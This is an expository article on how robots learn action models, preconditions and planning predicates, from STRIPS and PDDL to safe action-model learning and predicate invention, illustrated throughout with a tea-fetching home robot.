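# Robots that learn their abilities and choices from experience, and how to keep their behaviour compatible with people

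## What do designers write by hand for a robot, and why replace it with learning?

In robot learning, a robot acquires some of its abilities from data or from its own attempts, instead of from a program an engineer wrote. This matters most for robots that work around people in homes, hospitals and warehouses, because those places vary too much for anyone to program every case in advance. Learning also changes what engineers can promise about the robot's behaviour, since people can read and correct the lines of a hand-written program.

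Suppose somebody on the sofa asks a home robot with wheels and one arm for a cup of tea. The robot is on its charging dock, and a full cup is in the kitchen. The robot has to fetch the cup and hold it out within the person's reach.

### The tea robot on paper

Designers begin by choosing which facts the robot will keep track of. Each fact takes the form of a predicate, a statement about the world that is true or false, such as "the robot is holding the cup". Five predicates are enough here: where the robot is, where the cup is, whether the robot is holding it, whether the robot's hand is empty, and whether the cup is full. Next come the action models. An action model lists what must be true before an action can start (its preconditions) and what the action changes (its effects). In PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, the robot's two actions look roughly like this:

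```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (robot-at ?from)
  :effect (and (robot-at ?to) (not (robot-at ?from))))

(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?c - cup ?p - place)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?p) (cup-at ?c ?p) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?c) (not (cup-at ?c ?p)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

The words with question marks are blanks to fill in, so `move` covers a trip between any two places and `pick-up` covers any cup.

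This way of describing actions is more than fifty years old. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, set it out in a technical note about a program they were still building for robot research at SRI, an institute in California, and Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, took it to an international conference the next year. Each action in STRIPS came with a precondition formula, an "add list" of facts that become true and a "delete list" of facts that can no longer count as true. Write the state of the world as the set *s* of facts that currently hold. In the simplest version, an action *A* is allowed when every fact in Pre(*A*) belongs to *s*, and the state afterwards is

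*s′* = (*s* − Del(*A*)) ∪ Add(*A*).

For `pick-up`, Del contains "the cup is in the kitchen" and "the hand is empty", and Add contains "the robot is holding the cup". PDDL came out of a 1998 planning competition whose organisers wanted everyone to work on comparable problems in one notation. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) replaces the separate delete list with `(not ...)` among the effects, but the idea is the same.

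The designers then state the situation and the goal:

```
(:init (robot-at dock) (cup-at cup1 kitchen) (full cup1) (hand-empty))
(:goal (and (robot-at sofa) (holding cup1) (full cup1)))
```

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the first line to the second. STRIPS compared the present state with the goal, picked an action that would remove one of the differences, and treated that action's unmet preconditions as a smaller problem to solve first. The robot is not holding the cup. `pick-up` would fix that, but it needs the robot in the kitchen, and `move` would fix *that*. Once both are in place the only remaining difference is the robot's position, so the plan comes out as:

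1. move from the dock to the kitchen
2. pick up the cup in the kitchen
3. move from the kitchen to the sofa

If a second person wants tea in the study, the same two action models serve again with a different goal.

Two conventions keep the description this short, and both cause trouble later. First, any fact not listed in an action's effects stays as it was. Nilsson and Fikes explain that in an earlier system by Cordell Green, the designer had to add special axioms for everything an action does *not* change, such as the positions of other objects when the robot drives off, and the program might have to prove these facts again after every move. STRIPS required only the changes. But the effects of `move` don't include `full`, so in this model the tea stays in the cup no matter how fast the robot turns. Second, PDDL treats any fact missing from the opening list as false, unless the designer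 switches this convention off. If nobody listed a toddler on the kitchen floor, the robot plans as if no toddler were there.

### Beneath the plan and around it

Nilsson and Fikes separated the operator, a description that the planner works with, from the routine, the program that drives the robot's motors. Roboticists now tend to call such a routine a "skill", a reusable piece of behaviour that lasts many control steps. Grasping a cup, for example, is a skill that involves choosing where to put the fingers, finding a path for the arm that avoids the kettle, and closing the gripper firmly enough. A skill can end because it worked, because it ran out of time or because something went wrong, so the end of `pick-up` does not prove that the cup is in the hand.

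Inside the skill, a rule called the policy turns each new camera image and joint reading into the next movement. An engineer can write a policy as a set of equations, but it is usually a trained neural network. In vision-language-action models, the network is very large and takes an instruction along with the images.

A robot also has to choose which goal to work on, for example when the person wants tea, the doorbell rings and the battery is running low. One long-standing family of programs handles this with beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). The names come from a philosophical theory of how people decide, but in the software they label three kinds of record: the program's information about the world (beliefs), states of affairs it could try to bring about (desires), and the ones it has committed to (intentions). Rao and Georgeff (1995) connected the theory to working systems, including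 an air-traffic management program then being tested at Sydney airport.

*BDI Agent Architectures A Survey* describes a BDI program as a loop. The program takes in new events and updates its beliefs. It then finds plans that suit those beliefs by using plan-rules, each of which pairs a kind of event with a way to respond. Each intention is a stack of plans. An event from outside starts a new stack, while a subgoal adds a plan to the top of an existing one. The program carries out the next step of the top plan in one of its stacks, then repeats the loop. For the tea robot, the request starts one stack, the subgoal "get hold of the cup" adds a plan to the top of it, and the doorbell starts a second stack. Designers normally write the plan-rules beforehand, though some versions use a planner to make new plans.

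Ghallab and colleagues wanted PDDL to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning what actions exist and what they do. They deliberately left out "advice" about which actions to use for which goals, so the rule of choice is in the planner's search or in the plan-rules instead.

### Where a prohibition can go

Suppose the designers decide that the robot must never carry a full cup into a room where a small child is on the floor. They can add this rule to a written description by defining a predicate, `child-at`, and giving `move` a further precondition that either the destination has no child in it or the robot is not holding a full cup. The planner then cannot produce such a trip. A colleague or an inspector can read the line, and a program can check that every precondition holds in any plan. If the rule turns out to be too strict, because the robot now stops at the kitchen door even when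 the child is sitting safely in a high chair, somebody can edit that one line and every later plan will follow the new version.

It is hard to specify exactly what a robot must not do, as the history of PDDL shows. The 1998 language had a field for safety constraints, such as a rule that a software agent must not delete files without a backup on tape. But a plan was acceptable as long as no constraint was false at the end, so it could break one partway through and repair it later. Under that rule, a robot could carry scalding tea past a child if the cup ended up somewhere else. The next competition's version, in 2000, dropped safety constraints along with other unused features, according to *PDDL papers*, a list of the language's versions from the planning conference ICAPS. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, then proposed constraints on the structure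 of the whole plan. Every plan must satisfy the strong constraints, while breaking a soft one only lowers the plan's quality score.

That fixed the meaning of the constraints, but planning with them still takes a lot of computation. A common approach is to translate the problem into one without explicit constraints, which standard planners can solve. Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, report that existing translators scale badly and offer two new methods.

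All of these checks apply to the model, which can be wrong about the house. If the camera misses the child behind the armchair, `child-at` is false and the plan passes every check.

### What the description costs

Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, described the work of programming a robot by hand in a lecture, *Doing for our robots what nature did for us* (Oxford Computer Science Department, 2019). Her first job after a philosophy degree was to get a robot to drive down a hallway using unreliable sonar sensors. For weeks, the robot hit the wall, she fixed the program, and it hit the wall in a slightly different way, until she understood the sensors well enough to write a program that worked. She decided that "I didn't want to be in that loop anymore", and that she would design the learning algorithm and let the robot do the learning. This is one person's memory of an early robot with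 poor sensors, not a measurement of the effort involved. But the complaint has lasted. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) still counts the engineering effort of building and maintaining the descriptions that planners rely on among the main limits on planning.

The work also does not carry over from one home to the next. Kaelbling wants a robot that can come into a house and make tea, and she points out that it will have to learn how each house is organised and how each person likes their tea. Suppose the tea robot's description was written for a flat with no internal doors, so `move` has no precondition about doors. If the kitchen door is shut in the next home, the planner still produces the same three-step plan, and the robot drives into the door.

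Hand-written descriptions also leave out facts that nobody thought to include. Kaelbling showed her audience a photograph of a chaotic kitchen and said that nobody can count the ways it could vary, which include whether the grapes are mushy and when the people are coming home. For the tea, they include how hot it is, whether the floor is wet and whether the cup is cracked. The people who built these languages knew about the problem. Nilsson and Fikes conceded that a designer may be unable to name every fact that an action makes false. Ghallab and colleagues provided a marker for actions whose preconditions nobody fully knows, and the planner may use these actions only inside certain standard procedures. Better sensors would help with some of this, but Kaelbling observed that they will not reveal what is inside a cupboard or what somebody is thinking.

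None of this means a robot should learn everything. Kaelbling judges a robot's program by how well it would do on average across the places where the robot will have to work. By that test, a robot that welds one model of car in one factory needs hardly any learning, while a home robot needs a good deal. She also dismissed the idea of a robot that starts out knowing nothing, because nobody would let it into the house to break things while it learned to behave. Her group builds in some general mechanisms and has the robot learn the rest.

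### Learning from demonstrations and from reward

In learning from demonstrations, a person shows the robot what to do, often by steering its arm through the task many times. The robot records pairs (*o*, *a*), where *o* is what its sensors registered at one instant and *a* is the movement the person chose. Training then adjusts a policy π until π(*o*) is close to *a* across the recordings, for example by minimising the average of ‖π(*o*) − *a*‖². Nobody has to write down how to grasp a cup, but the method has known weaknesses. If half the demonstrators reach round the left of the kettle and half round the right, the average of the two movements goes straight into the kettle, so many newer methods learn a spread of possible movements instead of a single one. And a small slip can put the robot in a position that hardly appears in the recordings, a problem Quartey also raises, and the errors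 can grow from there.

In reinforcement learning, the robot learns by trying things rather than by copying examples. It receives a number, the reward, after each step or at the end of an attempt, and training adjusts the policy so that the robot receives more reward. The aim is usually to maximise the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early reward count for more than late reward. For the tea robot, a designer might set the reward at 1 when the cup reaches the sofa and 0 otherwise. A success detector, which can be a hand-written program or another trained model, judges whether the cup has arrived. The designer no longer has to describe how to do the job but still has to define success, and can forget a requirement, such as that the cup must contain tea, in which case the robot gets the same reward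 for delivering an empty cup.

### What it means for behaviour to be compatible with people

Human-compatible behaviour, as the term is used here, means that a robot meets three demands. It should do what its user wants, which may differ from the literal instruction. Someone who asks for "a cup of tea", for example, wants a fresh one even if they don't say so. The robot should also keep people physically safe, including those who gave it no instruction, such as a toddler. Finally, it should respect norms, the shared expectations about what may, must or must not be done in a situation. A robot can violate a norm without injuring anyone, for example by walking in on somebody getting dressed.

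The demands can conflict even in an ordinary house. The person on the sofa wants the tea while it is hot. The short way from the kitchen is along a hallway, where the robot would have to push rudely between two guests who are talking. The long way is through the playroom, which is dangerous because the child is on the floor. If the robot waits, the tea will go cold.

With Gerevini and Long's two kinds of constraint, a designer can make the playroom rule strong and the hallway rule soft, so the robot interrupts the guests if it has no better option. The designer still has to judge whether that ranking is right. Most people would let the tea go cold if the guests were comforting each other after a funeral, but would interrupt if the person on the sofa needed the tea to take urgent medicine.

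### The parts that learning can replace

Learning can supply the action models. After enough trips, the robot's own records would show that a full cup spills tea when the robot turns fast, an effect nobody wrote into `move`. Learning can also supply predicates the designers left out, such as one that distinguishes cups that are safe to hand over from cups that are too hot. It can supply the rule of choice too, with a trained policy picking the next step in place of the planner's search or the BDI program's plan-rules.

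The rule about the child works only if `move` correctly describes what moving does, `child-at` and `full` mean what the designers took them to mean, and whatever picks the next step checks the preconditions before the robot sets off.

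## How does a robot learn what its actions do?

Suppose the tea robot's designers have chosen its predicates, and its sensors can detect which of them are true at any moment, but nobody has written `move` or `pick-up`. An engineer steers the robot around the flat by remote control. For every action, the robot records which facts were true just before and just after it. A program then has to work out from these records what each action requires and what it changes.

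If the kitchen door was open every time the robot picked up a cup, the robot can't tell from its records alone whether the door has to be open. In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) take the cautious option in every such case and assume the condition is necessary. They wanted a method for machines that can't risk a failed attempt, such as tiny robots delivering a drug inside a patient's body.

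### Picking up a cup three times

Their conservative learner keeps as a precondition every fact that was present in all successful uses of an action, and records as an effect every fact that changed. Write each use of an action *a* as a triplet (*s*, *a*, *s′*), meaning the state before, the action and the state after. Then

Pre(*a*) = the intersection of all the states *s*

Eff(*a*) = the union of all the differences *s′* − *s*

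A state here includes negative facts, such as "the robot is not holding the cup", as well as positive ones. Suppose the robot has picked up the same cup on three days, with these facts beforehand:

| Before picking up | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in the kitchen | yes | yes | yes |
| Cup in the kitchen | yes | yes | yes |
| Hand empty | yes | yes | yes |
| Holding the cup | no | no | no |
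| Cup full | yes | no | yes |
| Door open | yes | yes | no |

After Monday, all six facts are preconditions. The cup was empty on Tuesday, so "the cup is full" is no longer a precondition. The door was open again, so "the door is open" remains one, and on Tuesday night the planner still cannot use `pick-up` with the door closed. On Wednesday the robot picked up the cup with the door closed, so "the door is open" is no longer a precondition either.

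The effects were the same each time: the robot was holding the cup, its hand was no longer empty, and the cup no longer counted as being in the kitchen. So the robot has reproduced the hand-written action for this cup and this room from three examples, with one redundant precondition (that it isn't already holding the cup). If the door had been open on Wednesday too, the robot would have gone on refusing some jobs it could do.

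### Why the resulting plans work

Stern and Juba call a learned action model "safe" if, in every state, any action the model allows is also possible in the real world and leads to exactly the state the model predicts. Any plan that an ordinary planner finds with such a model will then work in reality.

The half of the proof that covers preconditions is easy. A real precondition must have held every time the action succeeded, so it is in the intersection. The learned list can therefore include conditions that aren't needed, but it never omits a real one.

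The learned model can predict an action's effects correctly even when the records don't show all of them. Suppose that lifting the cup also switches off a warming plate underneath, but the plate was already off on all three days. The plate didn't change, so the learned model doesn't include this effect. But "the plate is off" was true before every use, so it becomes a learned precondition. The planner will use `pick-up` only when the plate is already off, and then the prediction is right.

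A planner using the cautious model may find no plan even when one exists. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, show that reducing this risk requires more records or more assumptions, because the method already yields the most permissive model that can be proved safe from the same examples. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) adds an optimistic model alongside the cautious one. If the optimistic model yields no plan, none exists. Failed attempts help build the optimistic model, whereas Stern and Juba's method uses only successful ones.

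The proof also needs strong assumptions. The sensors must report every listed fact correctly. An action must always have the same result in the same state, nothing else may change the facts while it runs, and its preconditions must be a plain list of facts that all have to hold. Juba and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors, but they are unlikely to hold in a family kitchen.

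### How many examples are enough?

Stern and Juba prove that the following number of trajectories, meaning records of whole successful tasks, is sufficient:

*m* ≥ (2 ln *d* · |*A*| / ε) × (|*X*| + log₂(2|*A*| / δ))

Here |*A*| is the number of actions, |*X*| is the number of variables that describe the state, and *d* is the largest number of values any variable can take. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner will then solve at least a fraction 1 − ε of new solvable tasks, provided they come from the same mix of tasks as the examples. If the mix changes, the plans are still safe, but the robot may find fewer of them.

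For example, six variables describe a robot in a small flat with three places, one cup and one door: the robot's position, the cup's position (three places or the robot's hand, so *d* = 4), whether the robot is holding the cup, whether its hand is empty, whether the cup is full and whether the door is open. The robot has nine actions, made up of six trips between places and one pick-up in each place. For ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 499 × 14.5, or about 7,230 trajectories. At one demonstration per cup of tea and ten cups a day, collecting them would take about two years.

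Much of this cost arises because the 2017 method treats every cup and every room separately. Juba and colleagues learn "lifted" actions instead, with blanks for the cup and the place, so a trip to the kitchen also teaches the robot about trips to the study. Their bound is

*m* ≥ (1/ε) × (2 ln 3 · *K* + ln(1/δ)),

where *K* counts the ways in which the blanks of each predicate can match the blanks of each action. In the tea domain *K* is 10, and the bound falls to 500 trajectories. It stays at 500 however many cups and rooms the home has. For their own example, a truck delivering packages, the figure is 324.

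These are worst-case guarantees, and the method needed far less data in practice. In tests on twelve domains from planning competitions, Juba and colleagues recovered the true action model from a single trajectory in eleven and from two trajectories in the twelfth. In the largest version of a floor-painting puzzle, their method needed 16 action triplets, against 52 for FAMA, an earlier learner with no safety guarantee. But these were simulated worlds with perfect records. The experimenters could also tell when to stop because they had the true model to compare against, and nobody has such a model of a home.

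### Quantities, gaps and camera images

Some preconditions concern quantities, such as a cup's weight or its distance from the edge of the counter. In *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models*, Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues (2023) plot each successful use of an action as a point, with one axis for each quantity. They allow the action anywhere inside the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. If the robot has lifted cups of 200 and 450 grams, it may lift one of 300 grams but not one of 460. This is safe if the real limits are linear inequalities that must all hold, because any state between two permitted states is then also permitted. They learn the action's effects by ordinary linear regression.

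With *n* quantities, Mordoch and colleagues' first algorithm needs at least *n* + 1 sufficiently different observations of an action before it allows that action at all. Their improved version can use an action after a single observation, but only in states that match it. They also show that no safe learner can be relied on to learn a precondition as simple as *x* ≤ *y*, for instance that the cup must weigh no more than the arm can lift at its current battery charge, although separate limits on each quantity can be learned.

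Records can also have gaps. *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) preserves the guarantee when the robot sees only some of the facts. The simpler of its two algorithms draws conclusions about a fact only where the records show it immediately before and immediately after the action.

A neural network that extracts facts from camera images will sometimes get them wrong, which is worse than missing them. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026) describes a system that learns to recognise states and actions while also learning the action model, using images without action labels. An optimiser then corrects some of the recognised states and the model so that they obey the logic of planning. In *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), a probabilistic model represents uncertainty about what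 an image shows separately from uncertainty about what an action does.

However, a model can fit the records well and still be unsafe. Juba and colleagues give the example of a model with all the right effects and no preconditions. It is consistent with every successful run anyone could record, but a robot that used it would try to pick up cups in rooms it hadn't entered.

### When the gripper sometimes misses

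Real grippers sometimes miss, and the conservative learner has no good way to record this. Suppose the gripper closed on air in one of the recorded uses of `pick-up`. "The robot is holding the cup" is already on the list of effects from earlier uses, and the lifted algorithm never removes anything from that list, so it would keep predicting success every time.

Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2011), in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, work that first appeared in 2007, give each action several possible outcomes with probabilities. A rule for the tea robot might look like this, with invented numbers:

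```
pick up cup c at place p
if the robot and c are at p and the hand is empty:
  0.85  the robot is holding c
  0.10  nothing changes
  0.05  something else happens
```

A planner can use these probabilities to decide whether to try again. A second try after a clean miss raises the chance of getting the cup from 85% to 93.5%. To learn such rules, a program searches for a fairly simple set that makes the recorded outcomes likely. Pasula and colleagues tested the approach in a simulated world of blocks where piles sometimes fell over and the gripper worked only on medium-sized blocks, and not reliably on those. They called such test worlds "almost ridiculously simplified".

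Their rules can also refer to objects that the action itself doesn't name, such as whatever is underneath the block the robot is lifting. The action `move` has blanks for two places but none for a cup, so the lifted conservative learner can't express that a trip can spill the tea. A rule in the style of Pasula and colleagues could express this by referring to "the thing the robot is holding".

The last line of the rule, "something else happens", covers outcomes that are too rare or too messy to describe. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014), which builds a planner on these rules, leaves such outcomes out to keep the rules compact and general. This is sensible for stacking blocks, but if a robot is carrying hot tea, the same line could cover both a scalding that happens once in a hundred trips and a cup that slides two centimetres.

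Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, extend the cautious approach to actions with random results. The guarantee has to be weaker, so they aim for plans that reach the goal about as often as the behaviour in the records did. A robot that learned from a clumsy operator may therefore fail about as often as the operator did. A home robot has to deal with both random results and hidden facts, a combination that *A Review on Learning Planning Action Models for Socio-Communicative HRI* (2018) called the least studied of the four it considered.

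### Asking a person what to do next

A robot that learns only from earlier records can get stuck halfway through a job because those records lack an action it needs. In *Efficient Interactive Decision-making Framework for Robotic Applications* (2017), Agostini, Torras and Wörgötter let the robot learn during the job. It plans with the action models it has, carries out only the first step, checks the result and plans again. If the planner finds no plan, the robot asks a person for the next action. The robot performs that action, and the learning program turns the observed change into a new action model, which the planner can use immediately.

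The new model starts with very few preconditions, only the earlier values of the facts that changed. Stern and Juba start from the other end, with every fact as a precondition. Agostini's robot will therefore try things that don't work, and each failure prompts the program to look for a missing condition. It compares many candidate sets of preconditions in parallel, using an estimate that stays modest while evidence is scarce. With the settings from their simulations, the estimated chance of success is

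*P* = ½ × (1 + (*n*₊ − *n*₋)/50),

where *n*₊ and *n*₋ count successes and failures. Two successes and no failures give 0.52, whereas simply dividing successes by attempts would give 1.

In one of their experiments, a teacher told a robot arm to push a marked counter four cells to the left, from one end of a five-cell row to the other. The path was clear, so the learned action required only that the counter was at one end and that the other end was empty. The experimenters then put another counter in one of the cells between. The arm pushed both along, the marked counter stopped short, and the program added the condition that this cell must be empty. They blocked a different cell, and the program added that one too. The action then required two of the three cells in between to be empty, but not the middle one, so a counter there could have caused the same failure.

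The numbers for the physical robots are small:

| Task | Instructions from the teacher | Unexpected results | Action models generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, 3×3 grid of counters | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| Robot arm, 3×5 grid of counters | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Humanoid robot, cups on a sideboard | 4 | 1 | 5 |

In each row the last number is the sum of the other two, because each instruction and each surprise led to one new action model. The simulations were larger, with ten runs of 400 puzzles, each on a 5×5 grid with eleven objects. Early in learning, the system completed about 80% of its plans without help or surprises, and it eventually stopped asking for help. An older method, OBSERVER, needed about as many instructions but produced more unexpected results.

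In interactive task learning, a person teaches a robot a whole task, not just the next action, by explaining it in conversation while the robot works on it. The explanation includes what counts as finished and what to watch out for. Somebody might tell the tea robot, "Bring it to whoever asked, and don't lift the cup unless the lid is on." The robot has to match these words to its predicates and actions, ask about anything it can't match, and store the result for next time. The remark about the lid gives the robot a precondition for lifting the cup that it might otherwise discover by spilling tea.

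In Agostini and colleagues' system, the teacher names only an action, using an on-screen menu that a spoken command could replace. The researchers deliberately don't ask the teacher to say which facts matter, because listing them for every situation would be hard work. I think that is a reasonable compromise for a task with counters on a grid.

 With hot tea, the missing conditions come to light through spills, and a longer explanation at the start looks cheap by comparison.

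### What "safe" leaves out

Stern and Juba call an action model safe if its predictions come true. Juba and colleagues note that reinforcement learning researchers use the word differently, for example to describe a robot that avoids undesirable states or can always get back to where it started. If the tea robot plans to push between two guests in the hallway and does so exactly as predicted, the plan was safe by Stern and Juba's definition, even if the guests minded.

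The rule about children shows how much the two meanings can differ. Suppose that in every recorded trip, the robot went to a room with no child in it. "There is no child at the destination" then remains a precondition of `move`, and the robot behaves as if somebody had forbidden it to enter rooms with children. One day the engineer steers it into the kitchen while the child is sitting in a high chair. The trip succeeds, so the learner deletes the condition, and the planner may now send the robot with a full cup into a room where a toddler is on the floor. The deletion is correct, because driving into a room doesn't physically require the absence of children. Designers who want the prohibition have to add it themselves and make sure that later learning can't remove it.

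Conservative learning also adopts the STRIPS convention that an action changes only what is listed in its effects. During learning, the program therefore attributes every observed change to the action. If someone shuts the kitchen door while the robot is picking up a cup, "the door is shut" becomes an effect of `pick-up`. A planner with the goal of shutting the door may then send the robot to pick up a cup. Agostini and colleagues acknowledge that the same assumption limits their method to controlled environments. They expect false effects to matter less as their estimated probabilities fall, but say that this remains unproven. Pasula and colleagues relax the convention by allowing stray changes to count as their "something else" outcome.

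None of this helps with a change that no predicate describes. Suppose the robot drips tea on the hall floor on every delivery, but the designers never defined a predicate for a wet floor. The recorded states before and after each trip still match the action model's predictions, so the model counts as safe, and more trips would only confirm it. To register the puddle, the robot needs a new predicate, which a designer has to supply or the robot has to learn.

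## How does a robot learn the concepts it plans with?

Predicate invention means learning new predicates, such as "the floor is wet", from data, so that nobody has to think of them in advance. A single camera image supports any number of true-or-false statements, such as that the curtains are drawn or that the handle of the cup points north. Tracking them all would slow a planner down badly, so a method for inventing predicates needs a rule for which ones to keep. The usual rule is that a predicate should help the robot plan. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025), the common aim of methods that start from ready-made skills is to learn symbols that can generate plans composed of those skills.

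### Where a skill can start and where it ends

In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) worked out which symbols a robot needs to plan with the skills it already has. They define a symbol as a name for a set of detailed states of the world, together with a test the robot can run on its sensor readings to check whether the current state is in the set. For example, "at the table" names every state in which the robot is close enough to a certain table.

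Take a plan with two steps, driving to the kitchen and picking up the cup. Let *Z* be the set of states the robot might be in at the start, and *Z*₁ the set of states it might be in after the drive. Let *I*₁ be the states from which it can drive to the kitchen, and *I*₂ the states from which it can pick up the cup. The robot can be certain of getting through the plan exactly when

*Z* ⊆ *I*₁ and *Z*₁ ⊆ *I*₂.

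Each further step adds another condition of the same form, and the goal counts as a final skill that can run only once the robot has reached the goal. Because the plan is certain to work if and only if these conditions hold, any other correct test must be equivalent to checking them. So to check any plan, the robot needs only a symbol for where each skill can start and a way to work out where that skill ends. The three researchers had already published a version of this result in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning* (2014).

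Working out *Z*₁ can be arbitrarily hard in general. But many robot skills bring a few things to roughly the same end state, wherever they started, and leave everything else unchanged. For example, `pick-up` moves the arm and the cup but nothing else in the kitchen. This is the STRIPS convention again, and it lets the robot write its symbols in PDDL.

By this theory, the robot learns a symbol for the puddle in the hall only if the puddle changes where some skill can start or end, for example because the robot's wheels slip on it. If only people slip on it, the robot can plan well without that symbol.

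Konidaris and colleagues tried the method on a two-armed robot called Anathema Device, in a room with a cupboard, a cooler, a bottle and a light switch. They programmed ten skills by hand, such as opening the cooler and turning the switch, but didn't write the room's constraints into a planning description. The robot needed both hands free to open either container, the open cupboard door blocked the switch, and when the lamp inside the cupboard was on, its glare kept the robot from seeing the bottle there.

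The researchers recorded 167 skill executions, choosing the skills themselves to get even coverage, and compressed each state (depth images, position and joint angles) into 30 numbers. The learning program produced 12 action models from this data. An ordinary planner then took 5 milliseconds to plan how to move the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard, and 4 milliseconds to plan how to move it back, although lining up the camera images during execution sometimes took 45 seconds. On the first task, the robot started in front of the cooler and opened it, but left the bottle there while it drove to the cupboard, switched off the lamp and opened the door. It then went back for the bottle.

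Some of what the robot learned was wrong. One action model gave a 4% chance that driving to the cupboard would flip the light switch, because of a compression error in a single recording. The robot also had no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard", which Konidaris and colleagues explain would have been redundant. The bottle could only be in the cooler, the gripper or the cupboard, so if it wasn't in the first two, it had to be in the cupboard. That inference fails if somebody leaves the bottle on a table, and the planner would then send the robot to the cupboard to fetch it.

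### Proposing predicates and scoring them

Most of the later methods produce more predicates than they need and then select. In outline, the program

1. proposes a pool of candidate predicates;
2. builds a classifier for each one, meaning a program that looks at a state and answers true or false;
3. runs the classifiers over the recordings and learns action models from the resulting facts, much as in the three days of cup-lifting above;
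4. scores different sets of predicates and keeps the best set.

Candidate predicates can come from geometry. Shah, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *From Reals to Logic and Back*, start from recordings of a robot's movements, with no predicates or named skills. They measure the objects' positions relative to each other and search for small regions that many successful runs pass through, scoring each region by the share of runs that enter it divided by its volume. A cup may stand anywhere in the kitchen, so the gripper's position in the room shows no pattern, but its position relative to the cup is repeatedly in the same small space around the handle. That region becomes a predicate, which a person would call "holding", and a move into or out of such a region becomes a high-level action. Shah and colleagues report that a handful of recordings let planners solve tasks with many more objects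 and longer plans than the demonstrations, both in simulation and on physical robots. In all tests, the robot could observe everything and actions had predictable results.

Candidates now come more often from a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts with skills but no predicates. The robot tries out sequences of skills, and the system prompts the vision-language model for a new predicate only when the current action models don't account for what happened. This occurs when the action models predicted success for two runs of the same skill but one failed, or when a successful run and a failed run of a skill appear to have had the same effects. If the tea robot lifted a cup on Monday and failed on Tuesday because a plate was lying on top of it, the system would give the vision-language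 model both runs, and the model might propose "nothing is on the cup". The system then uses the same model to check from each new image whether the predicate is true. It keeps a candidate if action models that use it separate successes from failures well enough across all the recorded runs.

Methods differ in the details of how they score a set of predicates. *Recover, Discover, Plan* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that Tom Silver and others introduced in 2023. It estimates how efficiently a robot can plan with a given set. A set scores well if a planner using it reproduces the demonstrated sequences of skills with little search. With too few predicates, the planner produces sequences that fail, such as reaching for a cup through a closed door, and with too many it wastes computation.

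Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ExoPredicator*, use probabilities instead. For a set of predicates Ψ, recordings *D* and the rules *L*(Ψ) that the program learns with those predicates, the score is

*p*(*D* | *L*(Ψ)) × *p*(*L*(Ψ)) × *p*(Ψ).

The first factor is high when the rules predict the recordings well. The second is higher when the rules are shorter, and the third is higher when there are fewer predicates. Twenty candidate predicates can form over a million possible sets, so the program starts with an empty set and keeps adding predicates that improve the score.

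Their rules also cover changes the robot doesn't make directly, such as a kettle coming to the boil after someone has switched it on. This helps with a problem in the conservative learner, which would treat a door shut by somebody else as an effect of the robot's own action.

### How well the invented predicates work

Yang and colleagues tested SkillWrapper in a simulated kitchen with five skills. Easy problems took up to 7 steps, hard ones up to 15, and ten problems were impossible, so that the right answer was to find no plan. The figures are averages over repeated runs:

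| Method | Easy solved | Hard solved | Impossible recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates and action models written by an expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| The simulator's own predicates, with learned action models | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| Vision-language model choosing each step directly | 46% | 14% | 20% |
| SkillWrapper with randomly chosen practice | 4% | 0% | 100% |

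SkillWrapper came fairly close to the expert on easy problems and fell well behind on hard ones. It scored 100% on impossible problems, but so did the version with random practice, which solved almost nothing else. The score is less impressive than it seems, because a robot can do well on impossible problems just by rarely finding a plan. On a real two-armed robot, SkillWrapper overtook the other learning methods within five rounds of practice.

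ExoPredicator needed only one or two training tasks, each with one demonstration, plus a few rounds of practice. It then solved nearly all the new tasks in three of five simulated settings and over 80% in the other two. Some of its failures came from a setting where the robot had to fill jugs from a tap without spilling. Water spills if the tap is running with no jug under it, or if the jug is already full. The program learned the first rule but not the second. A tea robot with the same gap would avoid pouring onto the counter but keep pouring into a full cup.

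Li and colleagues' system, ReSYNC, learns from failures. In one task, a robot fails to pick up a hammer because it is in a closed drawer. The robot learns to pull the drawer open through reinforcement learning, and the program then looks for a predicate that the planner can use to determine when to apply this skill. "The drawer is open" would work, but "the hammer is in an open drawer" fits the recordings equally well, because the robot has always opened the drawer to get the hammer. This second predicate is useless for putting anything else away. The program therefore generates simulated scenes with other objects near the drawer to distinguish between the two. In the first training stage, a version without this extra data did 10 to 36% worse. With the extra data, ReSYNC solved an average of 70% of tasks with new combinations of objects across four simulated settings.

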